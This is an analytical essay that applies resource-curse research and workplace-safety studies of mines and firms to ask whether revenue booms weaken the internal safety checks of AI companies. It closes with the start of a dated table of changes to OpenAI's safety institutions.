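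An AI company doesn't fit Beblawi's definition well, because its income depends on skilled staff continuing to work and customers continuing to buy. Its leaders still have to bargain, but donors and safety researchers lose influence, while large customers, chip suppliers and shareholders gain it. Whether safety suffers then depends on what the groups that gain influence want. A bank that uses a model for its accounts may insist on reliability, while a supplier whose sales depend on the company's growth has more reason to want the next model soon.

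Google DeepMind's parent company was already rich before the AI boom, so the boom has changed less about whom DeepMind's leaders depend on than it has at OpenAI and Anthropic. If safety institutions weakened at all three companies at the same time and in the same way, the rentier effect would be an unlikely explanation.

### Rules written during the boom

Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), a comparative study of oil states, emphasizes the order of events. Karl's main case is Venezuela, where foreign companies began pumping oil while the modern state was still taking shape. Officials there built a state around distributing oil money instead of collecting taxes. Businesses, unions and political parties organized themselves to get a share, which gave them a reason to keep the system as it was. Norway already had an experienced civil service and a working tax system when its oil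 arrived.

Strong institutions may survive a boom, as the comparison of Norway and Nigeria suggested. Karl's argument implies that a boom also creates institutions, and that these persist after the money has gone. This depends on early arrangements being hard to undo. Where they are, the damage should outlast the windfall. By contrast, a leader who buys support or a team that grabs compute has less to work with once income falls.

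Suppose an AI company first writes its rules for release testing while it is launching a model every two months. It may allow two weeks for testing because that fits the launch schedule. It then bases product plans, sales contracts and bonuses on two weeks of testing, so a proposal for six looks like a threat to the business. Hiring has a similar effect. If the company grows from 1,000 employees to 4,000 during the boom, at least three quarters of its staff have worked there only in that period, and few of them may remember a delayed launch.

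This mechanism is simpler to check than the others because the dates of a company's rules are fairly easy to establish. One can compare the rules from before and after the jump in revenue, looking at who can stop a release and how much time testers get. The comparison can mislead, since frontier safety frameworks are only a few years old, which leaves few rules to compare, and a later rule may be stricter simply because its drafters knew more about the dangers.

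### Signs to look for in a company

Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so none is proof on its own. The last column lists findings that would count against a mechanism, because someone who looks only for confirming signs will nearly always find some.

| Mechanism | What has to be true first | Sign in a company | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of staying in charge | Leaders could lose their posts and can use money or stock to keep them | After income jumps, leaders gain votes, appoint allies to the board or give large rewards to people who could remove them | Leaders accept new limits on their power while income is rising |
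| Voracity | Several strong teams draw on the same compute, and nobody enforces a division | Requests grow by more than new capacity, teams hold idle chips, and safety's reserved share goes to other uses | The reserved share holds, or one office divides the compute and teams comply |
| Rentier effect | Leaders once needed donors or safety staff and no longer do | Promises to those people lapse soon after the new money arrives | The company keeps costly promises to people it no longer needs |
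| Sequence | The company writes its rules or hires most of its staff during the boom | Newer safety rules give less time and less power than older ones, and stay that way when growth slows | Rules from the boom are as strong as earlier ones, or the company strengthens them once growth slows |

The same event can fit several rows. Suppose a safety team loses a fifth of its compute three months after the company doubles its capacity. If every shared project lost capacity while the largest teams gained, voracity is the likely cause. If the capacity went to a division run by the chief executive's allies, the leaders may be buying support. If the reserved share dated from an agreement with researchers who have since left, the rentier effect fits better. An outsider who learns only that the team lost compute can't tell which explanation is right, but a director could find out by asking for the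 allocation requests, the name of the person who decided between them and that person's stated reason.

### Where companies differ from states

The most obvious difference between an oil state and an AI company is competition. An oil state can sell at the world price however badly it governs, but an AI company that wastes its income on allies or idle chips will have less to spend on its next model and may lose its customers. Competition should therefore limit patronage and voracity, but it protects safety checks much less, because customers may not notice that a company has shortened its tests.

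Lane and Tornell's model assumes weak legal institutions. Companies in the United States work under strong ones, and courts will enforce a supply contract or a shareholder's rights. But a company's internal safety rules are mostly its own policies, which it can rewrite. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General is an exception, since it gives an outside authority a say. The law therefore does more to protect a company's money from being grabbed than to protect most of its safety institutions.

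Employees can resign far more easily than citizens can emigrate. A safety researcher who leaves takes scarce skills along and may draw public attention to the reason, so safety staff have bargaining power that taxpayers in an oil state lack. A boom can weaken that power, because employees who would forfeit valuable stock by leaving have a reason to stay and keep quiet. Resignations may also speed up the erosion of safety institutions when the people who leave are the ones who would have objected to the next change.

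Outsiders can sometimes buy a badly run company and replace its leaders, which they can't do with a badly governed country. This threat is weak where insiders control the votes, as Anthropic's founders do on most matters. A buyer also might not restore a lost safety check, since one who had paid for rapid growth might remove more checks.

Share ownership changes the calculation most. In Robinson and colleagues' model, a politician who loses office loses everything, but a founder who loses a post usually keeps the shares. If the founder has a 0.6 chance of staying and would still bear half of a later loss after leaving, the founder counts that loss at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its full value. Preventing a $150 million loss is then worth $120 million to the founder, so the $100 million of testing goes ahead. Shares have this effect only for losses that lower the share price. A disaster that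 mostly harms people outside the company would count for much less.

Shares can also give the people who operate the checks a conflict of interest. A ruler has to offer an auditor a job or a bribe to ignore a problem, but members of an AI company's safety team may already own stock that rises when a model launches on time. They then have a reason to approve the launch even if nobody pressures them. The resource-curse models don't include this conflict, which may matter more than the mechanisms they describe when a company's shares have just multiplied in value.

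## What windfalls did to governments

Under all four mechanisms, new money weakens the checks on whoever controls it. The evidence from governments supports this in some places but not in others. The best-known evidence compares countries, but it is also the least reliable because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. The strongest evidence comes from Brazilian towns whose income depended on formulas that their mayors couldn't change.

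### Countries compared with each other, and with their own past

In a 1995 paper, Sachs and Warner found that countries with a high ratio of resource exports to national income in 1971 tended to grow slowly over the next two decades. In a 2001 article, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences.

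Such comparisons can mislead. One family ruled Kuwait long before anyone found oil there, so a researcher who sets Kuwait beside Denmark may blame oil for a difference that is older than the oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past instead. In its simplest form, that kind of comparison is

D = aᵢ + bR + other influences

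Here D is the democracy score of country i in a given year and R is its resource income that year. Each country's constant, aᵢ, accounts for whatever doesn't change about it, such as its geography or colonial history, so the coefficient b reflects only what happened within countries as their resource income rose or fell. Using data from as early as 1800, Haber and Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic over the long run, and that if anything they became more democratic.

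Comparing a country with its own past can also mislead. A dictatorship that survives for sixty years shows no change in its democracy score, even if it would have fallen without oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to address this by also comparing resource-rich countries with resource-poor countries in the same region.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long data series hid a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and from about 1980 oil did seem to hold back democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, a boom weakens checks on a ruler only when the ruler controls the money. The equivalent question for an AI company is how much of its new income its leaders can spend as they choose.

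Later reviews haven't settled the matter. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Ross (2015) described considerable evidence for a political curse from petroleum "under certain conditions". Ross is a party to the dispute, and others are more sceptical. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, cite a 2021 review by Benjamin Smith and David Waldner that found the effect mainly in the Middle East. They report even less agreement about countries that were already democratic when the money came. Some researchers find harm there, some find none, and some find that oil made democracy more stable.

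*Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) is more informative than the other cross-country studies because it uses changes in world commodity prices, which most governments can't influence. It found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies and almost none in deeply entrenched autocracies, but made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. Windfalls may mainly threaten checks that are only partly established, since rulers can't remove strong checks and deeply entrenched autocrats have none left to remove.

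### How good institutions have to be

Sachs and Warner found no role for institutions partly because they entered them in their regression as a separate influence on growth. Torvik shows that the estimated harm from resources stays about the same when an index of institutional quality is added this way, and again when investment is added. But a separate term can only show whether countries with better institutions grow faster in general, not whether they handle resources better.

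For that, Mehlum and colleagues added an interaction term, which multiplies resources by institutional quality. They studied 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. R is the share of primary exports in national income in 1970, and Q is an index from 0 to 1 that averages ratings of the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that the government will seize property or break contracts. Allowing for initial income, openness to trade and investment, they estimated that

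effect of R on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 Q

The harm disappears when Q reaches 14.34/15.40, or about 0.93. If two countries both have a Q of 0.5 and differ only in that primary exports' share of national income is ten percentage points higher in one, the resource-rich country grows about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly. At a Q of 0.8 the gap is 0.2 points, and at a perfect score of 1 the resource-rich country grows about 0.1 points faster.

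The regression fits much better with the idea that good institutions prevent a windfall from doing harm than with the idea that they turn it into an advantage. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored above 0.93, and even a perfect score brought a very small gain, so the common summary that "resources are a blessing with good institutions" is too cheerful.

Measuring resources by primary exports as a share of the economy is also open to criticism. *Local natural resource curse?* (Borge, Parmer and Torvik, 2015) points out that this share rises when a country's other industries fail, so poor performance can make a country look rich in resources. Measuring the value of oil and minerals still in the ground has the opposite fault, because rich countries have had longer to search for them. Their known underground assets per square kilometre are about four times those of poor countries.

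The regression is also limited as evidence about safety checks. Its outcome is growth and institutions are only a condition, so it doesn't show whether windfalls weakened the institutions themselves. A companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), discusses that possibility and calls it a double resource curse, in which countries with bad institutions would lose income from the windfall and end up with worse institutions as well. Studies of local government come closer to testing this.

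### Brazilian towns on either side of a line

Brazil's federal government shares part of its tax revenue with municipalities according to population brackets. A municipality with fewer than 10,189 people has a coefficient of 0.6 in the formula. Just above that threshold the coefficient is 0.8, so the town is due a third more money than a slightly smaller one in the same state. The coefficient rises again at 13,585 people, 16,981 and several higher thresholds. These transfers provide about 40% of small municipalities' revenue, and mayors can spend 70% of the money as they like.

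A town of 10,250 people should be much like a town of 10,100 in everything except its transfers. A regression discontinuity design uses this. The researcher fits a smooth curve for how corruption changes with population, then looks for a sudden jump at the threshold. Since nothing else changes suddenly there, the money is the likely cause of any jump, and its effect is

(jump in corruption) / (jump in transfers)

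Suppose severe violations are 8 percentage points more common just above a threshold, where transfers are 400,000 reais higher. The effect is 2 percentage points for every 100,000 reais. The method fails if towns can manipulate their way above the threshold, for example by inflating their population figures.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) applied the design to seven thresholds and two mayoral terms between 2001 and 2008. Some towns received the transfers of the wrong bracket, partly because the law had frozen their coefficients after they lost territory. The paper therefore used the amount each town should have received, based on the national statistics office's population estimates, to isolate the part of its income that the formula caused. Towns did not cluster just above the thresholds in those estimates, and those on either side had looked alike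 in the 1980 census.

Brollo and colleagues measured corruption using federal audits of towns drawn by public lottery. Auditors found severe violations, such as fraud, over-invoicing or rigged bidding, in 46% of cases. The published article reports that larger transfers increased corruption and lowered the average education of candidates for mayor. In the final manuscript, from June 2012, the researchers estimated that a 10% increase in transfers made severe violations 7.3 percentage points more common (a relative rise of about 16%), reduced the share of the mayor's challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points (about 6%), and raised a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

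Bigger budgets alone don't explain the increase in corruption, because the share of audited money involved in severe violations also rose, by 0.88 percentage points from an average of about 2.1%. Most of the audited projects used other federal funds, so mayors seem to have become less careful with public money in general.

Exposed corruption hurt mayors' chances of re-election less in towns due larger transfers, which is the finding closest to the question of weakened checks. A lottery set the timing of the audits, so some voters learned of a mayor's corruption before an election and others only afterwards. When voters learned beforehand, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of money tied to severe violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percentage points, half the average for those eligible to run. That penalty was about a sixth smaller where the transfers due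 to a town were one standard deviation larger (about 40% of the average). On a simpler measure, which records only whether auditors found any severe violation, the penalty shrank by about two fifths. Much of the penalty took effect before the vote, as exposed mayors decided not to run or their parties dropped them.

*The Political Resource Curse Redux* (Jiang, 2024), a re-analysis, supports only part of this. Using the threshold method, Jiang found the same effect on corruption but no reliable effect on challengers' education or on re-election, though the smaller sample made real effects harder to detect. When Jiang instead followed towns over time, those that received more than the formula allowed had less corruption under the broad definition, which includes bad administration. Without the thresholds, this comparison is more open to bias, and Jiang suggests that the government may have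 favored cleaner towns. The effect on corruption therefore deserves a good deal of confidence, but the effect on who runs for office deserves much less.

### More services and more corruption

The same transfer scheme also improved education and reduced poverty. *The Impact of Intergovernmental Transfers on Education Outcomes and Poverty Reduction* (Litschig and Morrison, 2013) compares towns near the scheme's thresholds in the early 1980s, when those just above a threshold spent about 20% more per person over four years. By 1991, their young people had about 0.3 more years of schooling, literacy was about 4 percentage points higher, and poverty was about 4 points lower than the 64% in comparable towns. An extra year of schooling cost roughly $126, close to the national average, so most of the money can't have been lost.

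Oil revenue produced smaller gains. In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) found that Brazilian municipalities with more oil output received more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But housing, schools, infrastructure and household incomes improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all. Caselli and Michaels's evidence that politicians took the missing money is indirect. This result and the preceding one come from different decades and different kinds of revenue, so oil may not explain the difference between them.

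Litschig and Morrison argue that corruption and better services can easily increase together, since mayors with larger budgets can please voters and still take more for themselves. For the same reason, an AI company's reported safety spending is a poor measure of whether its internal checks still work. Evidence from the oil towns suggests that it is also a poor measure of what the money bought.

### Oil royalties and the strength of local institutions

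Bhavnani and colleagues tested directly whether the institutions a government had before a windfall change the windfall's effects. From 1997, a Brazilian law divided oil royalties among municipalities using a formula based on population, the oil price and the wells' position relative to the coast. Offshore wells are far out at sea and a single port services most of them, so they affect most coastal towns only through the royalties. The study covers 939 municipalities and four elections from 2000 to 2012. It measures institutional strength by the local taxes each town collected in 2000 as a share of its economy.

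Where the tax share was one standard deviation below the average, a standard increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points, or about 22%. Bhavnani and colleagues found no significant effect where the share was one standard deviation above the average. The effect disappeared at a tax share of about 4%, and roughly 60% of the municipalities were below that level.

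In the weaker towns, administrative spending, municipal employment and voter turnout all rose with royalties. Spending on health and education rose no more there than in stronger towns, so better services don't seem to explain the mayors' success. This pattern resembles the hiring of supporters in Robinson and colleagues' model, although the extra hiring was small. A 10% increase in royalties raised municipal employment per person by about 0.25%. Challengers in towns with windfalls were no less educated, which is another reason to doubt the effect on candidates that Brollo and colleagues reported.

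Tax collection is an indirect measure of whether anyone can restrain a mayor. A town that collects taxes well may also have richer and better-informed voters, though the result held after controlling for literacy, poverty and several other characteristics. Bhavnani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted local councils that oversee schools, public security and planning. They advise caution about this second result because the earliest council data date from after the windfall began.

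### Rich municipalities in Norway

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse, so it is a hard test of the theory. Some of its municipalities receive large sums from hydropower plants, mostly through property taxes, a natural resource tax and the right to buy power cheaply. In 2007, municipalities with hydropower income had about 15% more revenue per person than the rest.

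Borge and colleagues found that higher revenue made local services less efficient between 2001 and 2007. They measured efficiency as the output of six local services, including schools, day care and care for the elderly, divided by what the municipality spent on them. A badly run municipality might try harder to attract a power plant, so they predicted hydropower income from rainfall, steep terrain and river length, which no council controls.

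They then tested whether hydropower money did more damage than other revenue, as rentier state theory implies, and found that it did not. They consider this test less convincing than the first, and they doubt the theory anyway, since it doesn't explain why wasting a dollar of resource income is worse than wasting a dollar of tax. In Norway, the amount of money mattered but apparently not its source, which weakens a defense an AI company might offer, that its money is safe because it earned it from customers.

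Strong institutions did not prevent all harm, but the harm Borge and colleagues measured was waste. They did not test whether councils or auditors lost any power. Their study shows that a well-governed organization can become careless with new money, which is a smaller problem than escaping supervision.

### What to expect of a company

Before looking at any particular company, we should expect a windfall to weaken existing checks more often than it abolishes them. Brazil kept its elections, councils and audits throughout the period, but being caught did a mayor less harm where transfers were larger. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety committee that still meets and keeps its formal powers, but whose objections have weaker consequences for managers.

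The effect is probably moderate. Of 100 towns like those in Brollo and colleagues' sample, about 46 would have had severe violations anyway, and 10% more in transfers would have raised the number to about 53. If the extra money made no mayor more honest, it made the difference in only about one in seven of those 53 towns. For the same reason, success isn't necessarily to blame when a company grows rich and then weakens a safety rule.

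Anthropic's windfall was far larger than those of the Brazilian towns. A 10% increase in transfers raised a town's total revenue by only about 4%, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. No study of governments shows what happens at that scale. The effect may be much larger, but multiplying the Brazilian estimates wouldn't give its size, because the predicted share of corrupt towns would soon exceed 100%.

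The strength of the checks before a windfall should matter most. Most safety institutions at AI companies are new and easy for the companies to rewrite, so they resemble the towns with weak institutions or Caselli and Tesei's moderately entrenched autocracies more than Norway. Rules that an outside authority can enforce, such as those in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, should hold up better. These inferences apply findings about mayors and rulers to executives, and none of the studies measured anything like a decision to delay a product.

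Bhavnani and colleagues used a measure of strength from 2000 because the windfall might have changed later figures. An observer of an AI company can likewise look at what its safety institutions did before revenue jumped, especially whether any of them had delayed a launch that management wanted.

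## What cash and booms did to safety in other industries

Studies of workplace injuries are the nearest measured evidence on how new money might affect safety institutions at an AI company. The decisions they cover are closer to an AI company's than those in studies of governments, because the manager of a mine or factory regularly decides how much output to give up to protect people. Firms that received extra cash had fewer injuries, but mines had more injuries when the price of their metal rose.

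### Firms that received extra cash

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury logs from a large sample of workplaces every year. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched these logs to the accounts of 2,251 firms for 2002 to 2009. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year per 100 employees, counting only injuries that needed more than first aid or kept someone from their normal work. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year.

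Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three changes in cash that had little to do with how safely a firm was run.

| Event | Workplaces compared | Effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits that firms brought home | Those of firms with and without foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries when cash rose | Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each firm gained |
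| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those of firms with a lot of debt falling due and with little | 11.9% more injuries when cash fell | The two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces of firms with oil businesses, and similar workplaces of other firms | 8.4% fewer injuries when cash rose | Only 19 firms had oil businesses |

A one-standard-deviation change is large, almost 15% of a firm's assets in a single year. The tax holiday gave the affected firms access to cash equal to about 4% of their assets, and their injuries fell by about 2.4%. Each test has flaws, but they are more convincing together because a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

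Cash helped most in firms with a lot of debt. Estimates from the tax-holiday test imply that injuries did not fall at all in a firm without debt. Cash therefore seems to improve safety by ending a shortage, so a firm that already has enough gains little from more. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) is consistent with this. Injury rates rose by about 6% in the year after a state raised its corporate tax, but did not fall similarly after tax cuts. The evidence covers only 13 tax increases and 20 cuts.

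If AI companies are similar, more cash would do little for safety at Anthropic but could do more at OpenAI, whose finances are tighter.

### Metal mines when prices rose

No single American mine can move the world price of metals such as gold and copper. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used this to study US mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. They related changes in each mine's injuries to changes in the price of its metal one quarter earlier.

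When the price rose by 1%, a mine employed about 0.23% more people and its total working hours rose by 0.33%. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. Government inspectors on routine visits found 0.13% more safety violations, and 0.05% more violations that they attributed to serious negligence by the operator. The effect is moderate, since at this rate doubling the price would raise injuries per worker by about 11%.

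New staff account for part of the increase. Injuries to workers with less than six months at the mine rose by 0.15% for each 1% rise in price, compared with 0.05% for workers who had been there longer. Inexperience can't explain the rise among the longer-serving workers.

Charles and colleagues also found that prices from more than a year earlier had almost no effect on current injuries, so safety seems to have slipped during booms and recovered afterwards rather than eroded. But a federal agency writes the safety rules for mines and must inspect underground mines four times a year. A mine manager could neglect the rules during a boom but couldn't rewrite them, whereas an AI company can rewrite most of its own safety rules.

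To separate the effect of cash from the effect of demand, Charles and colleagues looked at companies whose mines produced different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price brings in cash that it can spend at the gold mine, where the ore is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal raised its injuries by about 0.12%, while a 1% rise in the prices of the metals from the company's other mines lowered them by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not mine had no effect on injuries.

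Cash therefore made these mines safer, as it did the firms that Cohn and Wardlaw studied. A boom in a mine's own metal also brought cash, but the pressure to produce more outweighed the safety benefit.

### Why cash and demand have opposite effects

Charles and colleagues explain both results with one model, in which a mine chooses its output, q, and its safety equipment, E, to maximize

pq − κA(q, T, E) − RE

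Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ is what an accident costs the company, R is the cost of financing a unit of equipment, and T is safety training. Workers can't dig during training, so T falls as q rises.

The company increases output until the price of one more unit equals the cost of the extra accidents it causes. Some of those accidents come from working harder and some from giving up training. When the price rises, the company can put up with more accidents and still make a profit on the extra output, so it produces more. The higher price also improves its finances, which lowers R, so it buys more equipment. The total effect on accidents is

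dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp)

The first term, the harm from more intensive work, is positive. The second, the harm from lost training, is also positive, because higher output reduces training and less training means more accidents. The third is negative, because the company buys more equipment, which prevents accidents. We can't determine from theory alone whether the two harmful terms outweigh the helpful one, but they did in the metal mines.

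Cash from a sister mine doesn't change p. An hour of digging is worth the same as before, so the company has no reason to raise output or cut training. The first two terms therefore disappear, leaving only the benefit of better equipment.

Suppose a mine has 100 accidents a year. After a price rise, harder work adds eight, lost training adds seven and new equipment prevents five, for a total of 110. If the same money had come from a sister mine instead, only the new equipment would have changed the total, and the mine would have had 95 accidents.

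In the model, output, training and equipment affect accidents independently. Charles and colleagues show that without this assumption, extra cash could raise or lower accidents. For example, better equipment might make fast work less dangerous, so the company might work faster. Similarly, an AI company that buys better automated tests may feel able to release models more often.

### Safety bought with money and safety bought with time

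In this model, equipment is an example of safety that a company can buy more of without slowing output. A mine can replace steel hoisting cable with synthetic cable, which costs more but recoils less when it breaks. An AI company can similarly hire safety staff, improve its testing tools and buy more compute for safety research.

Some safety measures, such as training workers, reduce output or cause delays. The aluminum producer Alcoa limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour, which prevented collisions but slowed the work. An AI company makes a similar tradeoff when it tests a model for longer before release or pauses model training.

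Money can replace some of this time. Cohn and Wardlaw note that a firm can keep up production by hiring more people or paying overtime while employees attend training. An AI company can likewise hire more testers and run several tests at once. But testers can't check a repair before developers have made it, and some faults may appear only after weeks of use.

A shortage of chips can have the opposite effect. Any compute an AI company gives to safety research is then unavailable for customers or the next model, so the research reduces output, as longer testing does.

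### What this predicts for an AI company

The model carries over to an AI company roughly as follows.

| In the model | At a mine | At an AI company | Expected change in a sales boom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output, q | Tons of metal | Number and scale of releases | Rises |
| Training, T | Hours away from digging | Testing before release, and pauses | Falls |
| Equipment, E | Safer machines and cables | Safety staff, tools and compute | Rises |
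| Cost of an accident, κ | Compensation, higher wages and bad publicity | Lawsuits, fines and lost customers | No change from the boom itself |

The prediction is that a sales boom gives an AI company a larger safety staff and budget but leads to shorter tests and fewer pauses. Nobody has tested this on AI companies.

The prediction could fail if customers pay more for a carefully tested model, because longer testing would then add to sales. A shorter test is not always evidence for the prediction, since better tools can finish the same work in half the time. An observer has to find out whether testers dropped any checks or ran out of time to complete them.

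A boom's net effect on safety should be worse at companies that already have easy access to money, because extra cash adds little to their safety spending. The mines fit this pattern. A 1% price rise increased injuries by about 0.07% at mines whose owner had no other mine, and by about 0.16% at mines belonging to a larger group. The difference is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence. It suggests that a division of a rich AI company, such as Google DeepMind, could be at least as vulnerable to a boom as a start-up.

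A large investment during a period of flat sales would help test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the investment should increase safety spending without shortening tests. But investors expect growth in return, so their money comes with more pressure than cash from a sister mine.

### Rare disasters and people outside the company

Workplace injuries may be a poor guide to the dangers that matter most in AI, partly because such injuries are common. The average mine in Charles and colleagues' data had almost two injuries a quarter, so a manager who cut training could see the result within months. An AI company that shortens its tests for catastrophic risks may see nothing go wrong for years, even if the shorter tests are inadequate.

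A company also pays for much of the harm to its own workers. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each additional injury costs a firm about $99,000, a significant part of it from the higher wages people demand for dangerous work. People outside an AI company can't demand higher wages from it in return for the risk they bear. They can sue, but the company can't lose more than it is worth.

Suppose an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $15 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected damage is $15 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. Suppose also that a delay would remove the risk but cost $7.6 billion, the basic estimate for 90 days at Anthropic. The delay would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer's shareholders. In the formal model, this means κ is too low, so the company releases too much and tests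 too little even before any boom.

There is some evidence that rare dangers can grow more than common ones. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied US coal mines whose private owners went public or sold them to publicly listed companies. Violations associated with low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2%, worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine. They found no sign that the listed companies took more of the risks most likely to cause an accident, so a director who looked only at common incidents could have missed most of the change.

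Coal mines also show that managers can give up productivity for safety once they take a rare danger seriously. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) looked at mines in the same state as a mining disaster. In the second year after the disaster, their productivity was 11% lower and their accident rates had fallen by between 18% and 80%. But these mines made the trade only after a disaster nearby had raised the expected cost of an accident. If the first AI disaster is a catastrophe, this kind of learning will come too late.

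Gowrisankaran and colleagues also estimate that the lost productivity cost about 2.5 times as much as the added safety was worth, so slowing down can cost more than it saves. But they valued injuries and deaths among miners, and the result could be very different for a danger to a large part of the public.

### Pressure from the stock market

Selling shares to the public brings a company both cash and pressure. In the accident model, the cash is like money from a sister mine, because it can pay for staff and tools without making a day's sales more valuable. Anthropic already had a lot of cash before it listed in November 2026, so this benefit is probably small and the pressure probably matters more.

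Part of the pressure comes from analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries in firms that met or just beat forecasts than in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. They put the difference at about 12% in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among firms that only just reached the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, or where output per employee had risen. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that managers under pressure cut both the money and the time they give to safety.

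For a listed AI company, the revenue forecast may matter more than the profit forecast. If revenue is slightly below the forecast in the last weeks of a quarter, launching a model early could make up the difference. Unusually short testing at the end of such a quarter would be a warning sign. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between meeting earnings forecasts and worker injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and among firms with many government contracts. In each case, someone could penalize managers for neglecting safety. The people an AI disaster would harm have no union, so the closest equivalent is an AI company's large customers, including governments.

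Evidence from companies that left the stock market points in the same direction. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) followed workplaces of listed US firms that private equity investors bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries per employee fell 11% to 15% relative to similar workplaces. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the firms were not just reporting fewer injuries.

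After firms went private, accidents fell more at those that many analysts had followed or whose big shareholders had traded often. This suggests that relief from short-term pressure helped, though Cohn and colleagues call that conclusion speculative. Executives they interviewed mentioned closer monitoring throughout the company, which a listed firm could also introduce. The study doesn't show that going public increases accidents, and an AI company couldn't expect fewer accidents merely from staying private.

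Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines is the more direct evidence on going public. The increase in danger at listed companies occurred entirely in years when coal prices were falling, whereas the metal mines became more dangerous when prices rose. Gilje and Wittry's explanation is that shareholders can't easily tell whether low prices or bad management caused a poor result, so managers take hidden risks to keep productivity up. An AI company could face both problems in turn, because a boom would make delay expensive and the first disappointing quarters after it would give managers a reason to hide risks.

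Gilje and Wittry reported in a 2022 revision of their paper that the harm also occurred mainly where the previous private owner had strong ties to the local community. Part of the cause may therefore be losing an owner who cared about the people at risk. This explanation would apply less to Anthropic, whose founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters when it went public.

Some evidence suggests that being listed on the stock market can improve safety. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries in listed firms than in comparable private ones and linked the difference to closer attention from regulators and the press. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more in listed firms than in private ones.

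This conflicts with the coal study on the overall effect of a listing, but the two may be measuring different risks. Reporters and regulators can count injuries more easily than they can judge the chance of an accident that hasn't happened. A listing might therefore make an AI company more careful about failures that outsiders would notice, such as a leak of customers' data, but do nothing to protect its tests for catastrophic risks.

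## Reading the record at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its safety rules, safety teams and legal form several times while growing rich, so people can find an episode to support almost any theory about money and safety. A dated table of every known change makes it harder to pick only those that fit a theory.

To build the table, an observer lists the company's safety institutions, then records each change to them, along with its date and the nearest large financial event. The observer marks each change "weakened", "strengthened" or "replaced" by comparing what the institution could do just before the change and just after it. If OpenAI and its critics disagree about the facts, the observer marks the change "disputed".

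### How the table can mislead

When a company raises money often, the timing of a change is very weak evidence that a large financial event caused it. If such events come every six months, every change falls within three months of one, and a change on a random date is on average six weeks from the nearest one. A condition in an investor's contract, or testimony from someone who heard the reason for a decision, is much better evidence.

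News coverage also favors losses, because a team's closure is more likely to make headlines than the renewal of its budget. It helps to start from a list of institutions rather than news stories, and to set a minimum standard of evidence. An anonymous post on longform.social claims that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stepped back from safety oversight in 2026. That would matter if true, but it needs confirmation from a company statement or a named reporter before it belongs in the table.

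Hindsight distorts the marks, because anyone who knows that a team closed in 2024 will tend to read its earlier setbacks as steps toward the closure. Adding up the marks would also be meaningless, since one reorganization can fill one row or four.

| Date | Safety institution | What changed | Nearest financial event | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Nonprofit control | The nonprofit sets up a company that can take investors' money, with a cap on returns | Microsoft invests $1 billion in July 2019 | Replaced |
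| November 2022 | Nonprofit board | A director later recalls learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion in January 2023 | Already weak |
| July 2023 | Compute earmark | OpenAI pledges 20% of its compute to alignment research | The same Microsoft investment | Strengthened on paper |
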